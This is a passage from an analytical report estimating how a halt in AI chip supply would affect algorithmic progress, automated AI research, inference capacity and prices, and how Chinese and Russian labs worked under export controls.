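*A*(*t*) = (1 + β*gt*)^(1/β)

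The growth rate at time *t* is *g* ÷ (1 + β*gt*), which keeps falling but never reaches zero. If the starting rate is 3.5-fold a year, *g* = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25. The growth rate would halve after 10 months if β is 1, and after 19 months if β is 0.5.

| Time since experimental compute stopped growing | Gain if β = 1 | Gain if β = 0.5 | Gain on the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6× | 1.7× | 1.9× |
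| 1 year | 2.3× | 2.6× | 3.5× |
| 2 years | 3.5× | 5.1× | 12× |
| 3 years | 4.8× | 8.3× | 43× |
| 5 years | 7.3× | 17× | 525× |

In a short cutoff, it hardly matters whether we project the gains from better algorithms using the trend or the fixed-compute model. After three years, the trend gives gains five to nine times as large.

Nobody has measured β by itself, but Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for the ratio λ/β at OpenAI. If doubling the experiments doubles the speed of progress, λ is 1 and β is about 1. If it takes four times the experiments to double the speed, λ is 0.5 and β is about 0.5. The starting rate matters less than one might expect. Even at Ho's tenfold a year, the gain after three years would be 7.9-fold if β is 1 or 20-fold if β is 0.5, compared with a thousandfold if the tenfold rate continued.

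A lab could raise *E* by moving chips from inference to research, but only once, and progress would then slow again in the same way. Hiring would help for longer. In a version of the model that includes human researchers, algorithmic progress would not fade if labs kept growing their staff 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI has done. With the paper's values, progress would settle at about 35 percent a year. AI systems that do research could add far more labor than hiring can.

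### AI researchers that need fewer experiments

The equation counts how much computation goes into experiments, but some researchers learn much more than others from each experiment. If AI systems became better at choosing experiments, the same chips would produce faster progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill directly.

Their benchmark has eight open-ended tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data or training a small language model. The AI system being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every system, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computation on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and gave them the same coding agent and computing budget. They used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

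A system's compute multiplier is the computation a human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computation the system needed. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for the expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled every three months since then.

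If this result carried over to frontier labs, it would overturn the pessimistic calculation. A multiplier of 2 has the same effect in the equation as twice the experimental compute. A lab whose computing power grows fourfold a year doubles it every six months, so a skill that doubled every three months would more than replace the lost growth in experiments. Algorithmic efficiency would rise 5.5-fold to 7.8-fold in the first year of a cutoff, faster than the trend before it. (This takes λ equal to β, at 0.5 or 1.)

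Other results in *TasteVal* support this view. Models are getting better at predicting how experiments will turn out, and a researcher who can predict a result can skip the experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks to make them more like real research, the multipliers of an older and a newer model fell by similar proportions, so harder conditions may lower the multiplier without slowing its growth. Labs may not yet be training their models for this skill, so little of the trend so far may come from deliberate effort.

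The multiplier measures how fast a system reaches a given score. The scores that systems reach with the full budget are less encouraging, having doubled only every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The models also tended to accept small improvements without checking whether they were due to chance, while the strongest human experts measured the random variation first. At a frontier lab, where a single test can occupy thousands of chips, that habit would waste a lot of computing time.

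The report's originality labels are harder to interpret. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the systems' final submissions, and none were labeled as containing a truly new idea. But none of the human experts' submissions were either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

Research skill also includes choosing which problem to work on, which *TasteVal* does not test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 percent of the time.

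The largest doubt is about scale, because all of *TasteVal*'s experiments fit on one H100 and quickly return a clear score. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the benefits of the most valuable changes appear only in large runs, even a brilliant researcher would need runs of that size, though good judgment could reduce how many a lab wastes.

AI systems that do research need chips to run, and during a cutoff those chips would be unavailable for experiments. *TasteVal*'s budget leaves out the computation that runs the systems, which is a large omission when hardware is fixed. Forty hours on an H100 cost $100 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn use, so at least $180 of the $282 was spent on running the systems. This share would be smaller for large experiments, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

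A doubling time of three months seems too optimistic for a cutoff lasting years, since the fast trend is less than a year old. If the multiplier returned to doubling every 14 months, algorithmic efficiency would rise 11-fold to 16-fold in three years. That is about twice the rise with no improvement in research skill, and about a third of the rise under the trend.

### Whether software progress could sustain itself

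Some researchers expect a stronger effect, in which better AI systems find better algorithms, which produce still better AI systems, and progress speeds up without new chips. A cutoff would matter much less if this happened. But each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so the feedback has to be strong enough to overcome that.

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

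- how much algorithmic efficiency rises for each increase in research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
- how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, which they put at about 6.5;
- how much research effort rises with each point of capability.

The last quantity therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. That works out to 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, but that the effect is growing with each generation of models. On these numbers, progress was not yet sustaining itself in mid-2026.

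Jaffe and Sherburn argue that this calculation omits the gain from better experiments. With their three-month trend included, the condition holds for most plausible values, provided AI systems direct all the research. If a third of research spending still went to human staff, the condition would hold only for the more optimistic values, and it would not hold at all once experiments made up more than about 30 percent of spending. Experiments probably do make up that much, since they used about 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

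*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an economic model in which chips and human staff are both fixed. In the model, progress accelerates only if AI systems take over new research tasks fast enough and the computing power needed to run them falls fast enough. Both conditions were met in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not a probability, and the uncertainty is mostly about how fast the required computing power falls. The figure is probably too high for a supply cutoff, because the model counts the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips those researchers would need for experiments and training.

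There is little direct evidence on whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier study tried to answer this using labs' past spending but got inconclusive results.

### Getting more work from the installed chips

Engineers can also make each chip do more useful work. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) divides the efficiency of AI computing into four factors: the silicon, the precision of the numbers, the structure of the model, and the systems that keep the chips busy. After a cutoff, the silicon in installed chips would stay the same, but engineers could still improve the other three factors.

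Lower precision means calculating with shorter numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second in 8 bits as in 16. Blackwell chips can also calculate in 4 bits, which the H100 cannot. Rounding errors can make training unstable or the model worse, so labs keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision. If 16-bit calculations still take up half of a training run's time, and engineers move all of them to 8 bits, the run takes three quarters as long, so the same chips can do 1.33 times as much work in the same time.

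Sparse models also save computation. In the usual design, called a mixture of experts, each word passes through only a few parts of the model. Gundlach and colleagues put the saving at about twofold, based on earlier studies. Many leading models already work this way, so much of the gain has been made. The table's figures for algorithmic efficiency also include this gain, so adding it again would count it twice.

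Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. A rise from 40 to 50 percent would let the same chips do 1.25 times as much useful calculation. Engineers get such gains by rewriting kernels, the small programs that control the chip's arithmetic, and by sending data to other chips while calculation continues. AI systems are well suited to this work because they can test within minutes whether a new kernel is faster.

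These gains have low limits. Utilization cannot exceed 100 percent, so a lab that starts at 40 percent can gain at most a factor of 2.5, and even that is unrealistic because chips spend some time waiting for data. Speeding up one part of a program also helps less as the other parts take up more of the running time. If two steps each take half the time, making one of them instantaneous only doubles the overall speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress driven by AI systems to follow this pattern, moving rapidly for a while and then stalling at the part that AI cannot improve.

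Together, the examples of lower precision and higher utilization give a gain of 1.33 × 1.25 ≈ 1.7-fold, about as much as six months of growth in the chip stock at 2.6-fold a year. Labs with poorly tuned software could gain more, and those that already train mostly in 8 bits would gain less. The same methods also let each chip serve more users.

### What would tell the views apart

The most useful experiment would be inside a lab. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, and measuring each team's progress. The test would be cheaper if AI agents provided the extra labor. If teams with more labor but the same chips progressed much faster, fixed hardware would be a weak limit. A still cheaper version is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, with twice the chips, and with both.

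Repeating the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues at a thousand times the computation, with improvements in data and later stages of training included, could test whether the savings from new methods depend on scale. If the savings were about the same at every size, algorithmic progress would be much less exposed to a shortage of chips. Current data on real models cannot settle this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated algorithmic progress from published models, but it had too few of them, over too narrow a range of training compute, to check whether that progress depended on scale.

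The results to watch on automated research are the final scores in *TasteVal* and whether similar tests on hundreds or thousands of chips give the same multipliers. If a cutoff stopped growth in experimental compute, the fixed-compute model predicts a gain of 2.3-fold to 2.6-fold after one year, while the old trend predicts 3.5-fold. Today's measurements are too rough to distinguish the two, but the difference would be clear after three years.

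## Serving users when capacity stops growing

Labs use better algorithms to reduce the computation needed both to train models and to answer users. They would need those savings in a cutoff, because they would start with very little idle inference capacity and demand would probably keep rising.

### What one accelerator can serve

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of accelerators a lab needs for inference depends on how many users it has, how many tokens each task takes, and how many tokens an accelerator can produce per second. Memory often limits that speed more than arithmetic does.

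Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each and fills 50 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The chip has to read all 50 gigabytes to produce one token. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so a single user would get about 67 tokens a second while the chip used less than 1 percent of its arithmetic capacity. Operators avoid this waste by batching: they read the model once to produce the next token for many users together.

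The chip's other 30 gigabytes hold the intermediate results for every conversation in the batch, which limits the batch's size. If these results take 0.15 megabytes per token, a conversation of 2,000 tokens needs 0.3 gigabytes, so 100 conversations fit and the chip produces about 4,200 tokens a second in total. If each conversation is 20,000 tokens long, only 10 fit, and the total falls to about 420 tokens a second.

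Agents use a lot of chip time because their conversations are long and they generate many tokens. An agent works through a task in many steps, and the files it has opened and the results of earlier steps stay in its conversation. Reasoning models also generate thousands of tokens of working before each answer. In the example, one H100 that is busy half the time could serve about 36,000 people who each receive 5,000 tokens a day in short chats, but only 18 people whose agents each generate a million tokens a day in long conversations.

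A person can also run several agents at once and leave them working overnight. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* names teams of agents, along with image and video generation, as the most visible sources of new demand in early 2026. The firm's own staff used billions of tokens in one week.

### Demand and slack in 2026

In May 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* that chip production had replaced electric power as the tightest limit on new computing capacity. More efficient models had not reduced total demand for computing power, because use had grown faster than efficiency.

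Rental prices support this account. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Half the providers the firm asked for just 64 Hopper chips had none left. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals and sells price data, so it benefits from interest in a tight market, but other price series also rose. Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, put the H100 at $3.28 in early September, up 22 percent in a month, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), a Korean news report. Companies that could not get Blackwell chips were apparently renting H100s instead.

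Even much older chips were in heavy use. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, quotes Nvidia executives as saying in February that cloud companies had sold out of Hopper chips and much of the six-year-old Ampere generation, which includes the A100. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) also reports that the typical on-demand price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025, when the arrival of Blackwell should have lowered it.

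New Hopper chips were much harder to sell. Nvidia sold only 23,000 of them outside China in the last quarter of 2025 and had about 700,000 H200s in stock. A buyer of new chips has to find power and space for them, and would rather use both for Blackwells. An installed chip already has power and space, so demand for installed chips is the better guide to how much Hoppers would be wanted in a cutoff.

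Princeton CITP had taken the fall in H100 rents to $2.10 by December 2025 as a sign of weak demand for older chips. Ornn's September price was 56 percent above that, though it comes from a different index. Rents for old chips depend on how many new ones are arriving, and almost none would arrive in a cutoff.

The market loosened at the end of the year. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of SemiAnalysis's data, reports that contract prices for the B300 and its rack version, the GB300, fell 10 percent in November, the first monthly fall for most contracts. Parekh reports that Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s and that SpaceX then offered them to others at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market price. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups had committed to too many servers and were quietly trying to rent them out (*Some AI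 Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

This slack would not last long in a cutoff. SemiAnalysis attributes the lower prices to new supply, including more than 600 megawatts that Nvidia's partners are bringing online and about 300 megawatts that customers abroad gave up because of new US export rules. At the density of the largest sites, 900 megawatts would hold about 1 million H100e, which is 2.5 percent of the baseline stock, or about nine days of growth at the recent rate. Much of the other capacity that renters expect in 2027 consists of chips that Taiwan has not yet shipped.

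AI companies have a little more spare capacity at off-peak hours. In March 2026, Anthropic made subscribers use up their session limits faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, which is 18 percent of the week, but left their weekly limits unchanged. Anthropic evidently had enough capacity then to serve the same users later in the day, so moving less urgent work to nights and weekends would help, at least until agents used up the spare capacity at those times too.

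### The falling cost of a given level of performance

Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance had been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold. Hardware accounts for little of this decline if its performance per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year, a figure CNAS cites from Epoch AI. The rest would have to come from smaller models, better software and thinner profit margins.

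These rates describe how cheaply a newer model can match an older one. Most customers don't stay at the old level of performance, so the average price they pay falls much more slowly. In early 2026, the average price of paid tokens fell from about 90 to 50 cents per million while the number of tokens nearly doubled, according to charts from the investment firm a16z reposted by Coinlive. Total spending therefore rose by about 11 percent.

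A more recent comparison also points to software. Between late August and late November 2026, Anthropic's token prices fell by 49 percent while the rental price of a B200 rose by 48 percent, according to Parekh. Cheaper hardware can hardly explain the fall in token prices, though Anthropic may have accepted a lower profit per token.

Labs have several ways to serve more tokens from the same chips:

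- **Smaller models.** Labs can make these by distillation. Halving the parameters roughly halves the arithmetic per token and frees memory for more users.
- **Lower precision.** Storing the example model in 4 bits instead of 8 would free 25 gigabytes. The H100 could then hold 183 short conversations instead of 100 and produce about 1.8 times as many tokens. It would still have to calculate in 8 bits or more.
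- **Caching.** An agent that takes 50 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each would reread about 1.3 million tokens if it started from the beginning every time. Keeping the earlier results in memory cuts this to 50,000.
- **Routing.** If 60 percent of requests are easy and a small model can answer them at a tenth of the cost, total computation falls by 54 percent. The users whose requests the system misjudges get worse answers.

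Large providers already batch and cache requests, so today's prices reflect part of this saving, and that part can't be repeated. With a fixed stock of chips, providers could still improve routing and distillation.

New chips have also made inference cheaper, and that improvement would stop. According to the newsletter coai, Nvidia's Vera Rubin system has five times Blackwell's inference performance and a tenth of its cost per token. Those are probably best-case figures, but Epoch AI also found that better memory and faster links between chips raised the world's capacity to run agents by a factor of about 1.8 in a year, on top of the growth in arithmetic speed. Software could not reproduce most of that gain on an H100.

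### A year in which demand triples

Suppose demand for tokens triples in the first year of a cutoff while software improvements halve the computation per token. The total computation needed rises by a factor of 3 × ½ = 1.5. If residual supply roughly offsets attrition, capacity stays about the same, so the labs can serve twice as many tokens as before, which leaves about one third of demand unserved.

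If demand grows by a factor *D* and software lets each chip produce *s* times as many tokens, the share of demand that goes unserved is 1 − *s*/*D*, or zero if *s* is larger than *D*.

| Growth in demand for tokens | Software gain of 1.5× | Software gain of 2× | Software gain of 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 3× | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 5× | 70% | 60% | 40% |

A 1.5-fold rise in work may be too low an estimate. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year measured, and rents for old chips still rose through most of 2026. Demand for computation, after savings from software, must therefore have grown at least about as fast as capacity. If demand grew 2.6-fold again while capacity stayed fixed, 62 percent of it would go unserved. That demand includes the labs' own need for research chips, however, and some users came only because prices fell.

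The next table shows how far a lab would have to go to close the one-third gap with a single measure.

| Measure | What it would take by itself |
|---|---|
| Higher prices | A rise of 50% if each 10% increase cuts demand by about 10%, or 125% if it cuts demand by about 5% |
| Usage limits | A cut of 48% for the heaviest users, if they account for 70% of tokens |
| Weaker default models | Moving 42% of tokens to a model that needs a fifth of the computation |
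| Chips from R&D | Half of R&D compute if the lab splits its chips evenly, or a quarter if inference has a third of them |

The larger price rise seems more likely than the smaller one. Many business users get far more value from tokens than they pay for them, and SemiAnalysis argues that if the return is five to ten times the price, rents could rise a lot before customers cut back. Its estimate of that return comes largely from its own and other enthusiasts' experience, so occasional users might leave sooner.

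Labs would probably combine the measures. If a price rise and usage limits each cut demand by 10 percent, and the lab moved 15 percent of the remaining tokens to the cheaper model, the serving workload would fall from 1.5 to 1.07 times capacity. A lab that split its chips evenly between serving users and R&D could cover the remaining shortfall with 7 percent of its R&D chips. A second year like the first would be much harder, because the lab would have to find the same savings again.

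### Revenue against research

Inference revenue helps pay for training, but both need the same chips. According to CNAS, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that "the most intense internal conversations we have" were about dividing computing power between teams. Total computing power was growing fast that year. If it stopped growing, every chip given to one team would have to come from another.

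A cutoff would probably leave the leading labs with too few chips but plenty of revenue. If prices rose by 125 percent and a lab served twice as many tokens, its inference revenue would be 4.5 times as high. The lab could spend little of that on new accelerators. It could outbid other renters for existing chips, but their owners would take much of the extra revenue as contracts came up for renewal. A lab whose supplier can end the contract on 90 days' notice, as SpaceX can with Anthropic, would lose that revenue sooner than one with a firm five-year contract.

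High prices would also increase the revenue a lab gives up when it uses chips for research. At Ornn's September price of $3.28 an hour, a million H100s would rent for about $7 billion over a 90-day training run. If rents doubled, the same run would cost about $14 billion, and managers would have to expect a much better model to justify it. A lab that stopped training could earn more for a while, but its customers would leave if a competitor released a better model.

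CNAS warns that every way of saving computing power means less revenue, slower progress and a weaker competitive position. The competitive loss would be less serious in a cutoff, because competitors would face the same shortage. Labs would also have reason to train smaller models for longer. A smaller model trained this way can match a larger one and needs less computing power to serve, so the extra training could free inference chips later. For the same reason, labs would be unwise to cut the experiments that make inference more efficient.

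Reserving the best-connected chips for training and running inference on the rest would ease the conflict between the two. SpaceX is already trying this. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company wanted to rent chips elsewhere to run its Grok model, so that all the capacity it had not leased out at Colossus 2 could go to training, according to 凤凰网. Musk also said rents were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer, while some tightly connected clusters were becoming more expensive (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). SpaceX was both renting out chips and looking for some to rent, so he had a financial interest in both claims.

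This division of work has limits. Musk wanted only GB300s that were already running. SemiAnalysis explains that large mixture-of-experts models run best on such racks, though H100s can still be the best value for some training. A lab that moved its users onto old chips would therefore serve its largest models slowly or replace them with smaller ones.

### What labs would probably cut first

Labs would probably cut free use and heavy use under flat-rate subscriptions first. Anthropic's peak-hour limits in March 2026 applied to free users and to Pro and Max subscribers. A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee pays nothing extra to run agents all day, while a business that pays by the token pays more as it uses more. Labs could also move agents from subscriptions to metered prices, which would reduce use and raise revenue.

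Companies would probably delay or cancel new products next. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that his company and others were limiting use and holding back new features and models because they lacked computing power. Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, also blames the shortage for outages at Anthropic and for products that OpenAI canceled. However, this source is a short blog post by an investor, and companies also cancel products for lack of demand. Video generation looks especially vulnerable because it uses a lot of computation and many of its users pay little or nothing.

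Coding agents and business customers with contracts would probably keep their capacity longest, though at higher prices. Other developers with short contracts would suffer before those with long ones. In early 2026, some large cloud providers stopped renting out single servers, and customers who already had on-demand chips held on to them. University researchers would be in a similar position to small startups, and CNAS warned that rising prices could exclude them even while supply was still growing.

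## What China and Russia did when cut off from the best chips

No AI lab has yet had to work without any new chips, but developers in China and Russia have lost legal access to the best ones. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. With its allies, it has blocked nearly all legal chip sales to Russia since February 2022. Both countries kept getting chips despite the restrictions, China in large numbers and Russia in small numbers.

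### The controls on China

The US export rules of October 2022 barred chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips, including the A100 and the H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast but had slower links. A year later the government barred those too. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has fast memory that suits inference. The government added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls in December 2024 and stopped H20 sales in April 2025, though it later let them resume.

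In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power Chinese developers could use up to about the end of 2025.

| Source of computing power | Thousand H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally before October 2022 | 63 | |
| Bought legally since then | 400 | 395–570 for all legal purchases |
| Smuggled | 452 | 194–1,345 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904 | 560–1,100 |
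| Rented in other countries | 1,026 | 600–1,800 |
| Total | 2,800 | 1,800–4,800 |

The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by then. Chips bought before the controls make up only 2 percent of it, so Chinese developers mostly relied on chips that arrived later.

The estimates for smuggled and rented chips are the least certain. The median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news that executives of one server maker, Supermicro, had allegedly planned to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. For rented chips, ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their capacity served Chinese firms, and none would say. A separate estimate, based on the computing power needed to train and serve China's models, also came to about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is reassuring, but ChinaTalk is confident of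 the total only to within a factor of ten.

Delays on the long connection to rented foreign chips seem unlikely to stop Chinese labs from using them for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspects they would. The chips that have to exchange data quickly are together at one site, and a lab in Beijing only has to send instructions and data and collect results. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

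The controls could also loosen. ChinaTalk left out Chinese orders for the H200, which regulators had not yet decided on. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### Huawei's chips and their foreign parts

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and was on course for 1.5 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The 2026 chips would add up to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), compared with the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

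Many of Huawei's chips contain foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both, and in Epoch AI's model it uses up the stockpile in 2026. About 510,000 of that year's chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. Most of these are 910Cs, which have a higher 8-bit speed than the newer Ascend 950, so they provide about 40 percent of the year's computing power.

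Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around what Chinese factories can make. Its logic dies are smaller than the 910C's, probably because a defect then ruins less silicon. Half of the 2026 chips are the 950PR version, which appears to use slower, more plentiful memory instead of HBM. Huawei intends it for reading users' prompts, which needs less memory speed than writing the answers. These workarounds raised output, but not enough to meet demand. Shilov (2026) reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

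Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how the shortage limits large sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment and used Huawei's sales to infer which chips it held. They put its computing power at about 81,000 H100e, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. All the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 would fill about nine such sites, with less combined computing power than Colossus 2.

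Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt, less than half of what the largest American sites get. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100e by early 2028, about 4 percent of the projected capacity of Meta's Hyperion site at that time.

### How far Chinese models trailed

Chinese models stayed much closer to American ones than one might expect from these numbers. The table gives dated estimates of the gap from Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026), and Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026).

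| Date | Comparison | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Most of 2025 | Open models' cyber skills, UK AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on narrow cyber skills, UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Chinese models generally, Ahmed | Possibly up to 9 months |

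The lag shows no clear trend, though the tests differ too much to rule out a small one. It also varies by task. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2026, ranked first for front-end coding and tied an OpenAI model in a broader text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached the level of one closed American model within 93 days but was still 11 to 12 points behind the best on another index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

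Some reports give the gap as a percentage of benchmark scores, which makes it look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October. When most good models score near the top of a test, a difference of a few percent can represent many months of work.

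### Getting by with fewer and weaker chips

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek trained its V3 model that year on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Because the links between H800s are slow, engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication. They also did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits and used a mixture-of-experts design with 671 billion parameters, only 37 billion of them active for each token. The run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3 405B, and DeepSeek reported better results than Llama's on most benchmarks.

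Later Chinese models are sparser still. The delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Ryan Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token and learned from 35 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that gives

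6 × 4.8 × 10¹⁰ × 3.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

He estimates that 50,000 chips could do this in about 33 days. Meituan also reduced how much of the earlier text the model processes at each step and moved some of the work from arithmetic to memory. LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier. LongCat shows that a large run on weak chips can work, but Meituan has not disclosed how long its run took or how much time it lost to failures.

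Huawei's chips compete better with Nvidia's in inference than in training. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Huawei Ascends in inference and eight to ten in frontier training. Liang reportedly told investors, in a talk that leaked in July 2026, that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equal to roughly 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. Cunningham calculates that these could handle DeepSeek's current paid traffic and much of its reinforcement learning.

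It is less certain how much DeepSeek uses Ascends for training. The company optimized V4 for them, and Reuters reported that it used them for some of the training, but nobody has shown that it used them for pretraining, the long first stage. SemiAnalysis had earlier reported that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to use Nvidia hardware for their most important runs. One reason is that the programming tools for Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI.

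More than efficiency kept Chinese labs close. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training on American models' outputs, though analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that this was not the whole explanation. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3's first training stage took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming that the model was trained on as much text as LongCat. That is a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4, which came out a year earlier. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold in that year, a gap of about sixfold remains unexplained. Distillation, faster algorithmic progress or a later training stage that the estimate leaves out could account for it.

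### Russia

Russia faced a stricter cutoff than China and had far fewer chips. The United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all restricted chip exports to Russia in 2022, and Nvidia stopped sales there in March of that year. Russia has no factory that can make a modern accelerator, so it had almost no legal supply left.

Russia's two leading AI developers are Yandex, which runs the country's main search engine, and Sber, its largest bank. In November 2021 they had five machines in the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. Yandex's three machines contained 3,776 A100s, and Sber's two contained 792 A100s and 1,200 older V100s. Together these chips amounted to about 1,500 H100e, a fiftieth of what Horinger has now.

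In June 2022 Yandex released YaLM, a language model with 100 billion parameters that it had trained for 65 days on 800 A100s, probably before the controls. It was smaller than OpenAI's GPT-3, which was already two years old. Running all of Yandex's A100s for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed would have provided about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of Llama 3 405B's total, and less than a thousandth of what the largest run at the end of 2026 would need on the earlier trend, but slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. Yandex's 2021 hardware could have trained a very good model for 2024 if the company had known DeepSeek's methods and been able to spare the chips from serving users.

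Yandex used a method that needs less computing. It said that it built YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in February 2025, starting from the weights of Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In Yandex's own tests, the model performed close to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released nine months before. That result reflects Alibaba's progress as much as Yandex's. Sber said it trained GigaChat 3 Ultra, a 702-billion-parameter model released in November 2025, from scratch. The model uses 36 billion parameters per token, so training it on 10 to 15 trillion tokens would have taken 8 to 12 months on Sber's 792 A100s. Sber had probably obtained newer chips by then.

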